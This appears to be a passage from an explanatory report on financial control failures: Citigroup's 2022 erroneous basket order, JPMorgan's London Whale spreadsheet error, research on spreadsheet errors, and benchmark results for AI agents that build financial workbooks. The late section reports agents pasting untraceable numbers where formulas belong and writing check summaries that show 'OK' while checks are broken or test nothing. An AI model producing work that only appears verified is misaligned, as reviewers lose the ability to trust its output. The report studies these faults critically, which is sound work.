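This is one person's account of one desk, and it gives no override rate. Citigroup could not have supplied one. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides of soft limits in PTE were appropriate, and Citigroup's compliance staff reported the same gap in its share-trading business that October. Without a count of overrides, managers could not tell which warnings changed traders' decisions and which ones everybody dismissed.

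A trader can reasonably dismiss warnings. Suppose a desk sees 20 warning boxes a day, or 5,000 in a year of 250 trading days, and one of those 5,000 marks a real error. Checking each box carefully for two minutes would take 167 hours, about a month of one person's work, to find that error. Few people would keep that up. A manager who wants traders to read the boxes has to remove most of them, for example by raising the soft limits that ordinary trades keep hitting.

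The final box held only two numbers, one of them more than 3,000 times too big, so overload does not explain the second click. A better candidate is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it oneself. PTE had already shown the trader the expected figure in a field that was normally right, and the remaining boxes may have looked like formalities. But habit or haste would produce the same click, particularly on a holiday morning when the usual tool was unavailable. The trader may also have misread a long row of digits, since neither regulator describes how the box displayed the amount. The published facts are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

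The FCA criticised Citigroup because the trader could override the warnings without scrolling through them. Forced scrolling would do little to fix this, since most people would hold down the arrow key without reading. A better warning box would begin with one line giving the basket's value and the limit, list the hard blocks separately, and group the other warnings by type.

A confirmation box can also require the user to enter information. The final box could have omitted the order's value and asked the trader to type the intended amount in dollars. The trader would presumably have entered 58 million, and PTE would have compared this with $196 billion and stopped the order. Re-entering the whole order might not have exposed the error, because a trader who believes the order is correct may well repeat the same number in the same wrong field. Typing the intended amount would slow every large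 trade by a few seconds, and it wouldn't help a trader who had misunderstood the client's request, since the typed amount would match the order.

### The people watching

Three groups at Citigroup could have caught the error after the trader sent it. The Algorithmic Service Desk normally watched orders from the firm's own traders. It was understaffed, with one post vacant for a year, and its staff were on scheduled leave that morning. At 08:48, eight minutes before the basket reached the market, it handed its duties to the Electronic Execution desk, which usually looked after outside clients' orders.

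Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, CitiSmart sent the Electronic Execution desk 284 alerts, each reporting an incoming order above $25 million. Together the orders were worth at least $7.1 billion. The monitoring screen showed that they came from a single desk and trader. Nobody on the Electronic Execution desk passed the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions about the drop, rang other trading desks and searched the newswires for a cause. A senior manager told them that the orders were Citigroup's own after the trader had cancelled them.

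The third group, E-Trading Risk and Controls, watched for disorderly markets with its own software. A filter removed 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts, and the remaining eight would have made the episode look minor. The team e-mailed the Electronic Execution desk at 09:31, 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. Nobody was required to acknowledge the message, as with Knight's unread e-mails.

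One team was overloaded with every alert, while filtering left the other with almost none. Neither saw the alerts combined into one line, such as "one trader, 284 orders, $189 billion". Software can easily add up alerts by trader, which is hard for a person who is also on the telephone.

Citigroup had reason to know about this weakness. In May 2018 an exchange rejected two of its orders, one to buy and one to sell 3.5 million shares in the same company, because they were too large. Citigroup's monitoring system did not link the two orders or rank its alerts by value, so staff handled them one at a time. They split the buy order and resubmitted 2 million shares of it to the closing auction, but did not see the alert for the sell order until the auction had ended. Without the matching sale, the purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.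 Its review recommended ranking alerts by size and urgency. Other firms may have the same thin staffing. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that some left a large volume of market-abuse alerts to a few people.

An absence of alerts can also mislead. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off some duplicate checks in its order router, and a software bug also disabled other controls, including the one that blocks repeated orders. In May the router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for a single share, more than a million in all. The exchange noticed before Citigroup's monitoring staff, who saw nothing unusual because the disabled control was what would have alerted them. The only way to learn whether a control that raises no alerts still works is to send it something it should block.

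The trader found the mistake by accident after opening a separate risk system at 09:07 to check that a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The system should have shown that Citigroup stood to gain from rising prices on about $1.075 billion of shares. Instead it showed an $800 million position in the opposite direction, growing quickly and concentrated in Europe. This figure came from actual trades, so the missing index price could not distort it. The trader went back to PTE and saw the problem.

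Cancelling the basket then took several attempts, until 09:10:30. At the average pace of selling, the algorithm would have sold about $350 million of the $1.4 billion in those three and a half minutes. Neither notice explains why the first attempts failed. A kill switch that takes more than one try has a serious defect, which staff can find by practising when trading is quiet.

The Frankfurt subsidiary had outsourced the monitoring of its computer trading to the London office, Nordot reported, but BaFin considered the subsidiary still legally responsible for the system's design.

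### A crisis threshold that nobody reset

CitiSmart had one control that responded directly to falling prices. It suspended trading in a share once the price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. The threshold was 5 percent from January 2015 until March 2020, when the pandemic made markets swing violently and the Electronic Execution desk raised it to 15 percent. The increase was sensible at the time, because 5 percent moves had become common and the control would have kept interrupting good orders.

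Nobody reviewed the change for more than two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. Citigroup put the threshold back to 5 percent on 5 May according to the PRA, or 6 May according to the FCA.

The PRA concluded that a 5 percent threshold would have "significantly reduced" the amount sold, and the FCA concluded more cautiously that it would have stopped additional orders. Neither regulator estimated how much less would have been sold. The index fell by just over 4 percent, so many shares may never have reached the threshold. The control also can't act until the price has moved, by which time the firm has sold shares at bad prices and affected other investors. It is a reasonable last defence, but it could not have replaced a limit on the basket.

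A threshold raised in an emergency could carry an expiry date, after which it returns to the old level unless someone renews it and gives a reason. Another option is to tie it to recent volatility:

$$T = k\sigma$$

where *T* is the threshold, *σ* is the share's typical daily price move and *k* is a multiple the firm chooses. If a share normally moves 1.5 percent a day and *k* is 3.33, the threshold is 5 percent. If typical moves triple to 4.5 percent in a crisis, it rises to 15 percent, and it comes down again as the market calms. The firm has to calculate *σ* from earlier days, because otherwise a runaway order would raise the volatility and so loosen its own limit.

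Elsewhere in the firm, limits were too easy to change. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders made about 985 changes to the maximum trade value in CitiQuote, a system that gives clients prices for equity derivatives. Each change needed a committee's approval, but the traders didn't know this and none of the changes was approved. Most did no obvious harm, as only 31 raised the limit. Still, a limit gives little protection if traders can reset it at will.

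A Citigroup review at the end of 2019 called for a limit change that technology staff still had not made six months after the request. The 2021 annual review of mandatory controls missed a threshold that the firm had documented incorrectly. The review's inventory also left out PTE's price and daily-volume controls, so reviewers working from it would not have examined them.

ESMA's 2026 briefing expects firms to document how they set each limit, using quantitative data, to revise the limits periodically, and to collect statistics on how often they trigger, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Such statistics would have helped with both of Citigroup's problems. If a price control almost never triggers after markets calm down, it is probably too loose, while a soft warning that traders override every time is probably too tight.

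### Would the new limits catch a smaller mistake?

The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of a whole basket. Citigroup's New York Delta One desk had used one since May 2013, with a limit of $4 billion by 2022, but the firm never extended it to the European version of PTE. PTE also had a hard block on orders above 95 percent of a share's average daily volume, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the CitiSmart algorithms. The FCA found that either control would have stopped every order in the basket. By 13 May 2022 Citigroup had added both in Europe and cut the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million.

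These limits deal easily with a $444 billion basket. A tenfold error is more difficult. Suppose the trader had used the right field but typed one zero too many, creating a basket of $580 million:

| Hard limit since May 2022 | Basket of $444 billion | Basket of $580 million |
|---|---|---|
| Whole basket: $4 billion | Stops it | Passes |
| Single order: $250 million | Stops many orders | Passes, unless one share makes up 43 percent of the basket |
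| Single order: 95 percent of average daily volume | Stops every order | Passes, except in very thinly traded shares |

The average order in the smaller basket would be about $1.7 million, and shares in large European companies trade many times that amount in a day. Only the soft limits and the final confirmation would remain as checks, and the trader clicked through both in 2022. The loss would be much smaller than in 2022, though. At that year's loss rate of 3.4 percent, Citigroup would lose about $18 million on the $522 million surplus, and probably much less, because smaller orders move prices less.

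The original mistake can also get through if the intended trade is small. Typing dollars into the quantity field multiplies the order by the index price, about 7,684, so a trader who meant to sell $500,000 would create a basket of $3.84 billion, just under the new limit. The average order would be about $11 million, and the daily-volume block would stop some shares and let the others trade. The mistake would stay under the limit for any intended trade below roughly $520,000, though it is unclear from the notices whether the desk ever made hedges that small.

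A lower fixed limit would block the desk's largest genuine trades, so a better way to close the gap is to base each hedge's limit on the client trade it covers. The client's futures gave Citigroup about $1.075 billion of exposure. If Europe outside the UK made up, say, 12 percent of the index, no hedge in that region would need to exceed $129 million. That limit would allow the $58 million basket and reject the $580 million and $444 billion ones. This method works only if someone books the client's trade correctly before the hedge goes out, and it doesn't help with trades that don't hedge a specific position.

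After the crash, ESMA (2024) and national regulators began a joint review of pre-trade controls by sending questionnaires to a sample of firms. Most had such controls, but their practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). Like the FCA's self-assessments, these questionnaires are weak evidence that a limit would work when the price feed is down.

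Testing would give better evidence, but Citigroup tested its controls one system at a time. The PRA criticised it for never testing how an order passed through all of them, including what happened after a trader overrode a soft warning. Staff could have run that test on a copy of the systems by disconnecting the price feed, typing 58 million into the quantity field, clicking through the warnings and measuring how much reached a simulated exchange. They could then have repeated the test with smaller errors until they found the largest one that no hard limit stopped.

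## JPMorgan, 2012: a risk model run by copying and pasting between spreadsheets

A risk limit protects a firm only if staff check it against a correct measure of the risk. In early 2012 the US bank JPMorgan Chase measured the risk of a huge portfolio of credit derivatives with a model that ran through a series of Excel spreadsheets, where a wrong formula understated how much the market was moving. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year. The press called the affair the London Whale, after the size of a London trader's positions. The spreadsheet error explains much less of the loss than some headlines suggested.

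The bank investigated itself first, and its Management Task Force published a report in January 2013. According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of the board agreed with the substance of the report. The bank also warned in the filing that other investigators might see the facts differently. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations did, and its March 2013 report, which drew on internal e-mails and recorded calls, was harsher on the bank's managers.

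### A day's loss in one number

The portfolio belonged to the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits the bank had not lent out. The portfolio held contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default on their debts. A bank that lends to companies can use these contracts as insurance.

The CIO tracked its risk with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss a portfolio should not exceed on most days. JPMorgan used a 95 percent daily measure, so a VaR of $100 million meant the bank expected to lose more than $100 million on one trading day in 20. VaR does not show how much more it could lose.

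A common way to calculate VaR is to take the market's changes on each of, say, the last 100 days and work out how each would change the value of today's positions. The fifth-worst result is roughly the 95 percent VaR, so the answer depends on measuring those past changes correctly.

The CIO believed its old model overstated the risk. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its VaR limit and helped push the whole bank over its firmwide limit, which managers temporarily raised from $125 million to $140 million, according to the Senate report. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) says they raised it because they expected a new CIO model to bring the figure down. The CIO also wanted to reduce the capital that regulators required it to hold against the portfolio. The people waiting for the new model therefore wanted a lower number, which probably made them less likely to search hard for mistakes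 in it.

### Dividing by the sum

The model used spreadsheets that someone had to fill in by hand, copying data from one and pasting it into the next. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* reported this from an appendix to the task force's report.

One step measured how far a rate had moved from one day to the next. The modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. With *r₀* as the old rate and *r₁* as the new one, the two formulas are

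$$\text{intended} = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{(r_0 + r_1)/2} \qquad\qquad \text{actual} = \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_0 + r_1}$$

If a rate rises from 4 percent to 6 percent, dividing the 2-point change by the average of the two rates, 5, gives the intended result of 40 percent. The spreadsheet divides by their sum, 10, which gives 20 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, the error halves every measured change and therefore halves the volatility calculated from those changes.

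Dividing by the average is reasonable because it gives 40 percent both for a rise from 4 to 6 and for the fall back to 4. Dividing by the old rate gives 50 percent for the rise and 33 percent for the fall.

If a simple position loses $2 million for every 1 percent rise in the rate, a 40 percent rise costs $80 million, but the faulty formula would give a VaR of $40 million. With a limit of $60 million, the position would be over the limit but appear to be $20 million below it. The real portfolio was more complicated. *The Importance of Excel* (The Baseline Scenario, 2013) quotes the task force's conclusion that the error probably halved the measured volatility and so reduced VaR. The task force could not tell by how much VaR fell, whether the error affected every instrument, or when it had entered the spreadsheet.

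The wrong divisor and the manual copying were separate problems, though press accounts tend to run them together. Fortune's *Damn Excel* (2013), for example, put them side by side. The wrong divisor would have given the same result if the data had arrived automatically. With manual copying, someone can paste yesterday's column or paste over a formula, and neither mistake leaves a record. The task force did not trace the wrong divisor to a copying mistake.

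### Approval on a promise

The bank's Model Review Group approved the model in late January. According to *The Importance of Excel*, by the law professor James Kwak, the group noticed the manual spreadsheets and some other problems but approved the model anyway, on the understanding that the CIO would automate it. After the losses, the group discovered that the CIO hadn't done so and found the formula error.

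The task force judged that the review had not been rigorous enough and had focused on the model's method and on test results the CIO supplied. This would explain how a wrong divisor could get through, since a reviewer who read that the model divides by the average would approve the method without learning that the spreadsheet cell did something else. US supervisors' guidance on model risk had called for independent validation since 2011, but a reviewer can validate a method without checking the cells that carry it out.

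A one-minute test with small numbers would have exposed the fault. A rise from 4.00 to 4.04 is about 1 percent, but the spreadsheet's formula gives 0.5 percent. The January review could have caught the error this way only if it was already in the spreadsheet. If someone introduced it later, the bank would have needed to repeat the test after every change.

The size of the drop in VaR was another clue. According to the Senate report, the new model immediately cut the CIO's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The formula did not cause all of that drop, since the CIO had designed the model to give a lower figure. Reviewers could have run both models on the same positions and changed one element at a time until they had explained the whole $66 million difference. This would probably have revealed the halved volatility.

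Backtesting, which compares past VaR figures with the gains and losses that followed, would have been slower. If daily results follow a bell curve, losses exceed a correct 95 percent VaR on one day in 20 and exceed a VaR half that size on about one day in five. Over 60 trading days, this means about 12 breaches instead of three. But backtesting needs accurate daily results, and the SEC found that the bank's ineffective check on the traders' valuations had left losses hidden in the first quarter of 2012. A VaR that was too low could have passed because the recorded losses were also too low.

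### What lost the money

The loss came from the trading strategy. *A factor-model approach for correlation scenarios and correlation stress-testing* (2018) recounts that by the end of 2011 JPMorgan's senior managers expected credit conditions to improve and wanted less protection against defaults. They also wanted to cut the portfolio's risk-weighted assets, the figure from which regulators calculate a bank's required capital. Closing positions was the obvious way to do this, but the traders instead added new ones on both sides of the market. Some would earn income and gain if companies' credit improved, and others would gain if it worsened. The income and gains from the first group were supposed to pay for the losses so far that year.

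The Senate report found that the portfolio's net notional value grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of 2012. When prices moved against the bank, it held far too much to sell quickly. *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, reports that the task force blamed a misguided plan to cut risk-weighted assets and a series of management failures. The bank had authorised the positions, unlike those behind most other trading losses of this size.

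On 10 May 2012 the bank disclosed a loss of about $2 billion since the start of April. The SEC put the eventual loss at nearly $6 billion, and the Senate subcommittee put it at no less than $6.2 billion. New Statesman printed a higher figure, "up to $9bn". Neither investigation worked out how much smaller the loss would have been with the right formula.

The new model ended the CIO's breach of its VaR limit and left the traders room to add positions. It is doubtful that a correct VaR figure would have stopped them. The Senate report lists more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January and April, and the portfolio kept growing despite them. In January, managers had responded to excessive VaR with a higher limit and a new model, and they might well have done the same again. Still, senior managers across the bank looked at VaR, and another large breach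 in February or March would have been a chance to question the strategy while the portfolio was smaller. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May.

### How often people get spreadsheets wrong

Wrong formulas are common in large spreadsheets. Much of the evidence comes from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has collected audits of spreadsheets in use at firms and laboratory experiments in which people build a spreadsheet from a written problem.

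More careful audits found errors in a much larger share of spreadsheets. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists seven audits that found errors in 24 percent of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods unlikely to catch a majority of the errors. In *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008), the four most recent and better-designed audits found errors in 91 percent of 54 spreadsheets. Panko's later total, reported in *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (2010), is 94 percent of 88 spreadsheets. The experiments in the table's last two rows come from *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008).

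| Evidence | Spreadsheets | Share with an error | Cell error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven audits, old and new | 367 | 24% | not given for the total |
| Four better-designed audits | 54 | 91% | not given for the total |
| Panko's later total | 88 | 94% | 5.2% (43 spreadsheets) |
| Students working alone, 2000 | 35 | 86% | 4.6% |
| Students in groups of three, 2000 | 15 | 27% | 1.0% |

The audit samples probably overlap, so they can't be added together, and firms and consultants do not pick spreadsheets for audit at random.

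Sources also define the cell error rate differently. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* divides the number of wrong cells by the number of cells with formulas, whereas *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes the same 5.2 percent as a share of cells. In a sheet with 1,000 cells, 200 of them formulas, ten wrong formulas give a rate of 5 percent by the first definition and 1 percent by the second. Some counts leave out cells that are wrong only because they use an earlier wrong result. *Spreadsheet Errors* gives rates of 1.1 to 2.5 percent on that basis.

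Even a low error rate matters when a result depends on many formulas, because the chance of at least one error grows with each formula, as it does with each run of an AI agent. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 100 formulas is 63 percent at a rate of 1 percent per formula and more than 99 percent at 5 percent. Panko's *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) gives expected error rates within that range and describes the resulting probability of a wrong bottom line as overwhelming.

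That is too strong for many real spreadsheets, because people copy formulas and copy the errors with them. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* cites a later audit of 50 working spreadsheets, by Powell and colleagues, in which one mistake affected about ten cells on average. If 100 cells contain only ten original formulas, each used in ten cells, and each original has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of any error falls from 63 percent to just under 10 percent, but each error affects ten cells.

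Many errors do little harm. Powell and colleagues separated cells that gave a wrong result from poor practice, where the result is right but the way the cell is built could cause errors later. For *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), Panko asked the heads of two spreadsheet-auditing practices about serious errors, and their data suggested that about 5 percent of all spreadsheets contain a "show stopper". This figure reflects only two people's experience, but it is more useful to a risk manager than 94 percent. At that rate, a bank with 2,000 spreadsheets would have about 100 with a dangerous error and would not know which ones they were.

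Publicised failures can't show how often spreadsheets fail, because nobody reports the ones that worked, but they do show how simple the mistakes are. In one case from *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026), extra zeros made Kodak overstate its severance costs by $11 million in 2005. In another, a University of Toledo formula projected a rise in enrolment instead of a fall, leaving a $2.4 million gap in the forecast.

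### Controls for spreadsheets that matter

No firm can check every spreadsheet closely, so it has to start by listing the ones it uses to set prices, release payments or test limits. *The Importance and Criticality of Spreadsheets in the City of London* (2007), based on 23 interviews, recommends that firms identify and rank their critical spreadsheets, then test, correct and control them. Two interviewees volunteered recent errors that had contributed to losses or other trouble worth "many tens of millions of pounds".

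JPMorgan's Model Review Group knew about the spreadsheets, but the bank had no way to enforce the promise to automate them. An approval that expired after, say, 60 days would have forced the CIO to finish the work or return to the old model.

Locking the formula cells in a spreadsheet stops users from typing or pasting over them, while the input cells stay open. Locking takes almost no effort and suits a process that depends on pasting. It would not have corrected the divisor, however, and locking a sheet before testing it preserves any errors it already contains.

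The best protection against a wrong formula is to have a second person rebuild the calculation from the written method, without seeing the original, and run both versions on the same data. At JPMorgan the rebuilt version would have given 40 percent where the original gave 20. The same check works on workbooks that AI agents build, provided the same agent doesn't build both versions. It fails if the written method is wrong, because both versions will then contain the same mistake. It is also expensive, which is another reason to have the inventory first.

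Panko's experiments give some support for using more than one person. The groups of three made about a fifth as many cell errors as students working alone, but there were only 15 groups, and their members worked together rather than rebuilding the spreadsheet separately. Panko and Sprague found no significant difference in error rates between undergraduates and business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience.

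Version control keeps every saved version of a spreadsheet and records who changed it, when and why. Software can compare two versions cell by cell, so a changed divisor appears as one line in a list. With such a record, the task force could have determined when the error was introduced and which VaR figures it affected.

Automating the data feed, which JPMorgan's reviewers had asked for, removes copying errors but can lead people to stop checking the source. *The Role of Spreadsheets in the Allied Irish Bank* (2009) describes a fraud at Allfirst, the bank's US subsidiary, where the currency trader John Rusnak manipulated the spreadsheet that calculated his VaR. Risk staff had once checked exchange rates by hand against a Reuters printout. In 2000 an analyst proposed a spreadsheet that took rates directly from Reuters, so that nobody would need to check them. Another analyst later found that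 the cells for the yen and the euro, the currencies Rusnak traded most, took their rates through his own computer. Allfirst took about six months to fix the problem after she found it.

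## AI agents that build and edit financial workbooks

An AI agent can now build a complete financial workbook from a written request, with linked sheets for sales, loans and cash, or edit one that a firm already uses. This removes some of the manual copying that JPMorgan's risk model depended on, but it leaves a reviewer with thousands of cells that no colleague wrote. The evidence on how well agents do this work comes from tests, mostly with invented companies, rather than from documented losses.

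The best agents handle simple tasks well. On harder tasks, they often get the answer wrong, and sometimes they produce a correct answer in a workbook that breaks when someone changes an assumption.

### Three routes into a workbook

The first route is an add-in that puts the agent in a panel inside Excel. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are available this way. The user types a request, and the agent reads and changes cells in the open workbook.

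An agent can also write and run a program that creates or alters the file, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex do. The Claude website works in much the same way when a user uploads a file in the chat and downloads a new one.

The third route is a programming interface, or API. A firm's own software sends the workbook's contents to the model, the model returns actions such as "put this formula in this cell", and the software carries them out. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) built such a system with 19 permitted actions. It recalculated the workbook after every change and rejected invalid formulas.

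A reviewer gets something different from each route:

| Route | What the reviewer has afterwards | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Add-in | The edited workbook and the conversation | What the overwritten cells used to contain |
| Code | A new file, plus the program if someone saved it | Calculations done in the program, whose results arrive as plain numbers |
| API | A log of every action, if the firm's software keeps one | One important change among thousands |

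The API log is the most complete record, but Claude Opus 4.6 needed 3,138 actions for a single complex task, too many for anyone to read line by line.

### MBABench: tasks from modelling competitions

MBABench, first released in May 2026 and since revised to include newer AI models, tests whether agents can build whole workbooks. Its 202 tasks come from two competitions, the Financial Modeling World Cup and the discontinued ModelOff, and from the training company Wall Street Prep. In one task, the agent receives a description of a fictional company that an investor might buy. The agent must build linked profit, balance sheet and cash flow forecasts and calculate the investor's return over ten years.

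The researchers scored each task from 1 to 6 on its scope (*S*), modelling (*M*), financial knowledge (*F*) and Excel skill (*E*), and rounded the weighted average to get a difficulty level:

$$D = \frac{S}{3} + \frac{M}{3} + \frac{F}{6} + \frac{E}{6}$$

Level 2 tasks need no deep financial expertise. A recent graduate could not do a level 4 task without help from an experienced modeller, and level 5 tasks are hard even for experienced modellers. No task reached level 6.

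An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared each finished workbook with a reference solution and marked it on three groups of criteria:

| Group | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Starting values, plus and minus signs, final results, whether the task is complete |
| Formula | Readable logic, correct ranges, handling of errors, no typed-in numbers where a formula belongs |
| Format | Order of the sheets, number formats, alignment, colours, readable layout |

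The format of these workbooks matters as well as their accuracy, because other people have to read and change them. In 2008, an unclear spreadsheet led Barclays to buy 179 more assets than it meant to from the collapsed bank Lehman Brothers.

Claude Code had the best score at level 2, with 92.4 out of 100, and Codex had the best at level 4, with 72.6. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, came first overall. Other products built on the same model, Claude Fable 5, were close behind, followed by those built on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same models did much worse in the researchers' own API system, where Fable, Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol led, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and then Grok 4.20. The software around a model (its harness) therefore matters a good deal, but Yen and colleagues could not find out why because they could not see inside the commercial products.

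Experts marked some of the same work to check the AI judge, and 92 percent of its 408 verdicts (17 criteria for each of 24 workbooks) matched theirs. About 33 verdicts differed, or more than one per workbook. That is accurate enough to compare agents over many tasks, but not to approve a single workbook. The check covered only the Claude website and the two Excel add-ins, so it left out the products with the highest scores.

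Another weakness of the composite score is that the researchers chose its weights, and they acknowledge that any weighting is subjective. A firm that cares about correct totals but not fonts might rank the agents differently.

### MBABench-2.0: new tasks and a pass mark

The competition tasks had been public for years, so models might have seen solutions in training, and the researchers could release only 38 of the tasks. In October 2026, a team with some of the same members published a second version with 101 new tasks, all public, in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026). The new version replaces the three groups of criteria with 129 individual criteria and gives every agent house rules on matters such as how to show negative numbers. About half the tasks are at level 4 or 5, and the longest would take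 an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours.

To pass a task, an agent must answer every numerical question correctly and fail no more than a handful of the other criteria. The best agent, Codex running GPT-6 Astra, passed 16 percent of the tasks, and many agents passed none. Each agent tried each task only once, so the 16 percent could easily be several percentage points too high or too low.

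The average score looks much better, at 90.1 out of 100 for Claude Code running Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting, but correct final answers count for only about 10 percent of it. A workbook with a wrong answer could still score almost 90, and returning the original file unchanged would earn around 50.

The share of tasks with correct answers is probably the most useful figure for a firm that would tidy up the formatting itself. On tasks of medium difficulty and above, the most accurate agent got every answer right 59 percent of the time, and on the hard ones 45 percent. Poeltl and colleagues sorted the wrong attempts by cause:

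| Cause | Share of wrong attempts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paid a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Compared profit including other income with a budget that excluded it |
| Failed delivery | 15% | Left every answer cell blank |
| Faulty construction | 11% | Modelled 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Let the share of customers using a product rise above 100% |

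The first two causes accounted for 85 percent of the wrong attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52 percent for the weaker agents. Better models mostly eliminated broken formulas and blank sheets, which software can detect, but they did not make fewer misreadings, which are harder to find because the workbook looks complete.

One task required agents to produce a company's daily accounts for ten years and then answer 130 questions. Only Claude Cowork with Fable 5.1 answered all of them correctly. Even its workbook failed overall, because it broke when important inputs changed substantially.

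There is no human pass rate for comparison. The researchers argue that it would depend on who took the test, how long they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work. They are right, but a manager choosing between an agent and an analyst would still want to know how often analysts pass. Panko's audits found errors in 94 percent of working spreadsheets, so analysts might fail many of these tasks too.

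An AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, marked most of the criteria. It agreed with experts on 96.4 percent of 1,152 verdicts but missed 11.1 percent of the real faults, so the pass rates are slightly too high. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products did best, helped fund the work. Another concern is that a GPT model marked GPT agents, but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers regraded three agents' work with Claude Fable 5.1.

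Neither version covers Google's Gemini 4 Argon or any of Meta's Muse models. On 29 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, a test of financial analysts' tasks, with 65.4 percent. *APEX Benchmarks*, from Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, lists other recent models missing from both versions, including Gemini 4 Carbon and Muse Wonder 1.0. Results from one finance test do not carry over easily to another. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash came second in the Vals AI test but passed no task in MBABench-2.0.

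Editing an existing workbook is a separate skill. The second version of SpreadsheetBench tests financial modelling, debugging and charts in business workbooks. Claude Opus 4.6, the top entry on one of its leaderboards, scored 34.89 percent. Except for charts, the benchmark mostly checks whether cell values match a reference. This check cannot detect the two faults described next.

### A right total from the wrong cells

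In one MBABench task, the Claude website had to add up a company's results for the previous four quarters. Its formula covered a range that was off by one quarter. The quarterly figures were so similar that the answer was still right, and only inspecting the formula revealed the error.

Suppose a bank lends a company $180 million on condition that the debt stays below four times its profit for the latest four quarters. The total should run from the first to the fourth quarter of 2026, but the agent's formula starts and ends one quarter too early. In millions of dollars:

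| Forecast | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Q4 2026 | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 46 | 46 |
| Weak final quarter | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 5 | 41 | 46 |

With the original forecast, both totals put debt at 3.9 times profit. When an analyst cuts the final quarter's forecast to $5 million, the correct ratio rises to 4.4 and the company breaks the loan's condition. The workbook still shows 3.9 because the changed cell lies outside the range.

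A reviewer can find this fault by typing 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 into the cells for the five quarters. The correct formula returns 11,110 and the faulty one 1,111, so the digits show which cells the formula includes. The test takes a minute on a copy of the workbook and works for any simple sum.

### Numbers where formulas belong

An agent can do a calculation in its own program and paste only the result into the workbook. The Claude website did this in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, where the numbers were correct but nobody could trace them. Yen and colleagues found the same problem in the Excel add-ins and ChatGPT Pro, and in one case Claude's add-in had entered an entire financial model as plain numbers. In their API system, GPT-5.4 filled 24.7 percent of the cells on its answer sheets with plain numbers.

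A workbook is most misleading when only some of its formulas are missing. Take a shop that sells 1,000 lamps at $20 each and pays $15 for each one. The agent pastes in the revenue but uses a live formula for the cost:

| | 1,000 lamps | 1,200 lamps, live formulas | 1,200 lamps, pasted revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost | $15,000 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Profit | $5,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |

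All three figures are right on the day the agent delivers them. But when the owner tries a higher sales forecast, profit appears to fall by $3,000 instead of rising by $1,000, and she might decide against ordering more lamps. If the agent had pasted in every number as a fixed value, none of the figures would have changed and she would probably have noticed.

A smaller version of the fault is a number typed directly into a formula. Claude's add-in put 0.26 in a cost formula instead of a reference to the cell that held this ratio, so a later change to the ratio on the assumptions sheet would not have changed the cost.

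The agents in MBABench-2.0 usually added a sheet of checks, with one cell on the front page that summed them up. This ought to help, but in dozens of workbooks the summary could show "OK" while some of the checks were broken. Grok 4.6 used this formula in one of them:

`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"FAIL")=0,"OK","FAIL")`

It counts the cells that contain the word "FAIL". A check that has itself broken displays an error such as #VALUE!, which the formula doesn't count, so the summary stays at "OK". Citigroup's order system had a similar defect when it let a trader continue after the check on the basket's value could not run. If all 24 rows hold checks, a safer formula counts the ones that passed:

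`=IF(COUNTIF(D7:D30,"OK")=24,"OK","FAIL")`

A check may work correctly and still test nothing. For example, Codex set one forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does.

### Closing the books every month

Building a financial model is usually a one-off job, whereas bookkeeping repeats. At the end of each month, an accountant "closes the books" by recording the remaining transactions, comparing the accounts with bank statements (reconciliation) and finalizing the balances that the next month starts from. A mistake in January therefore carries over into February.

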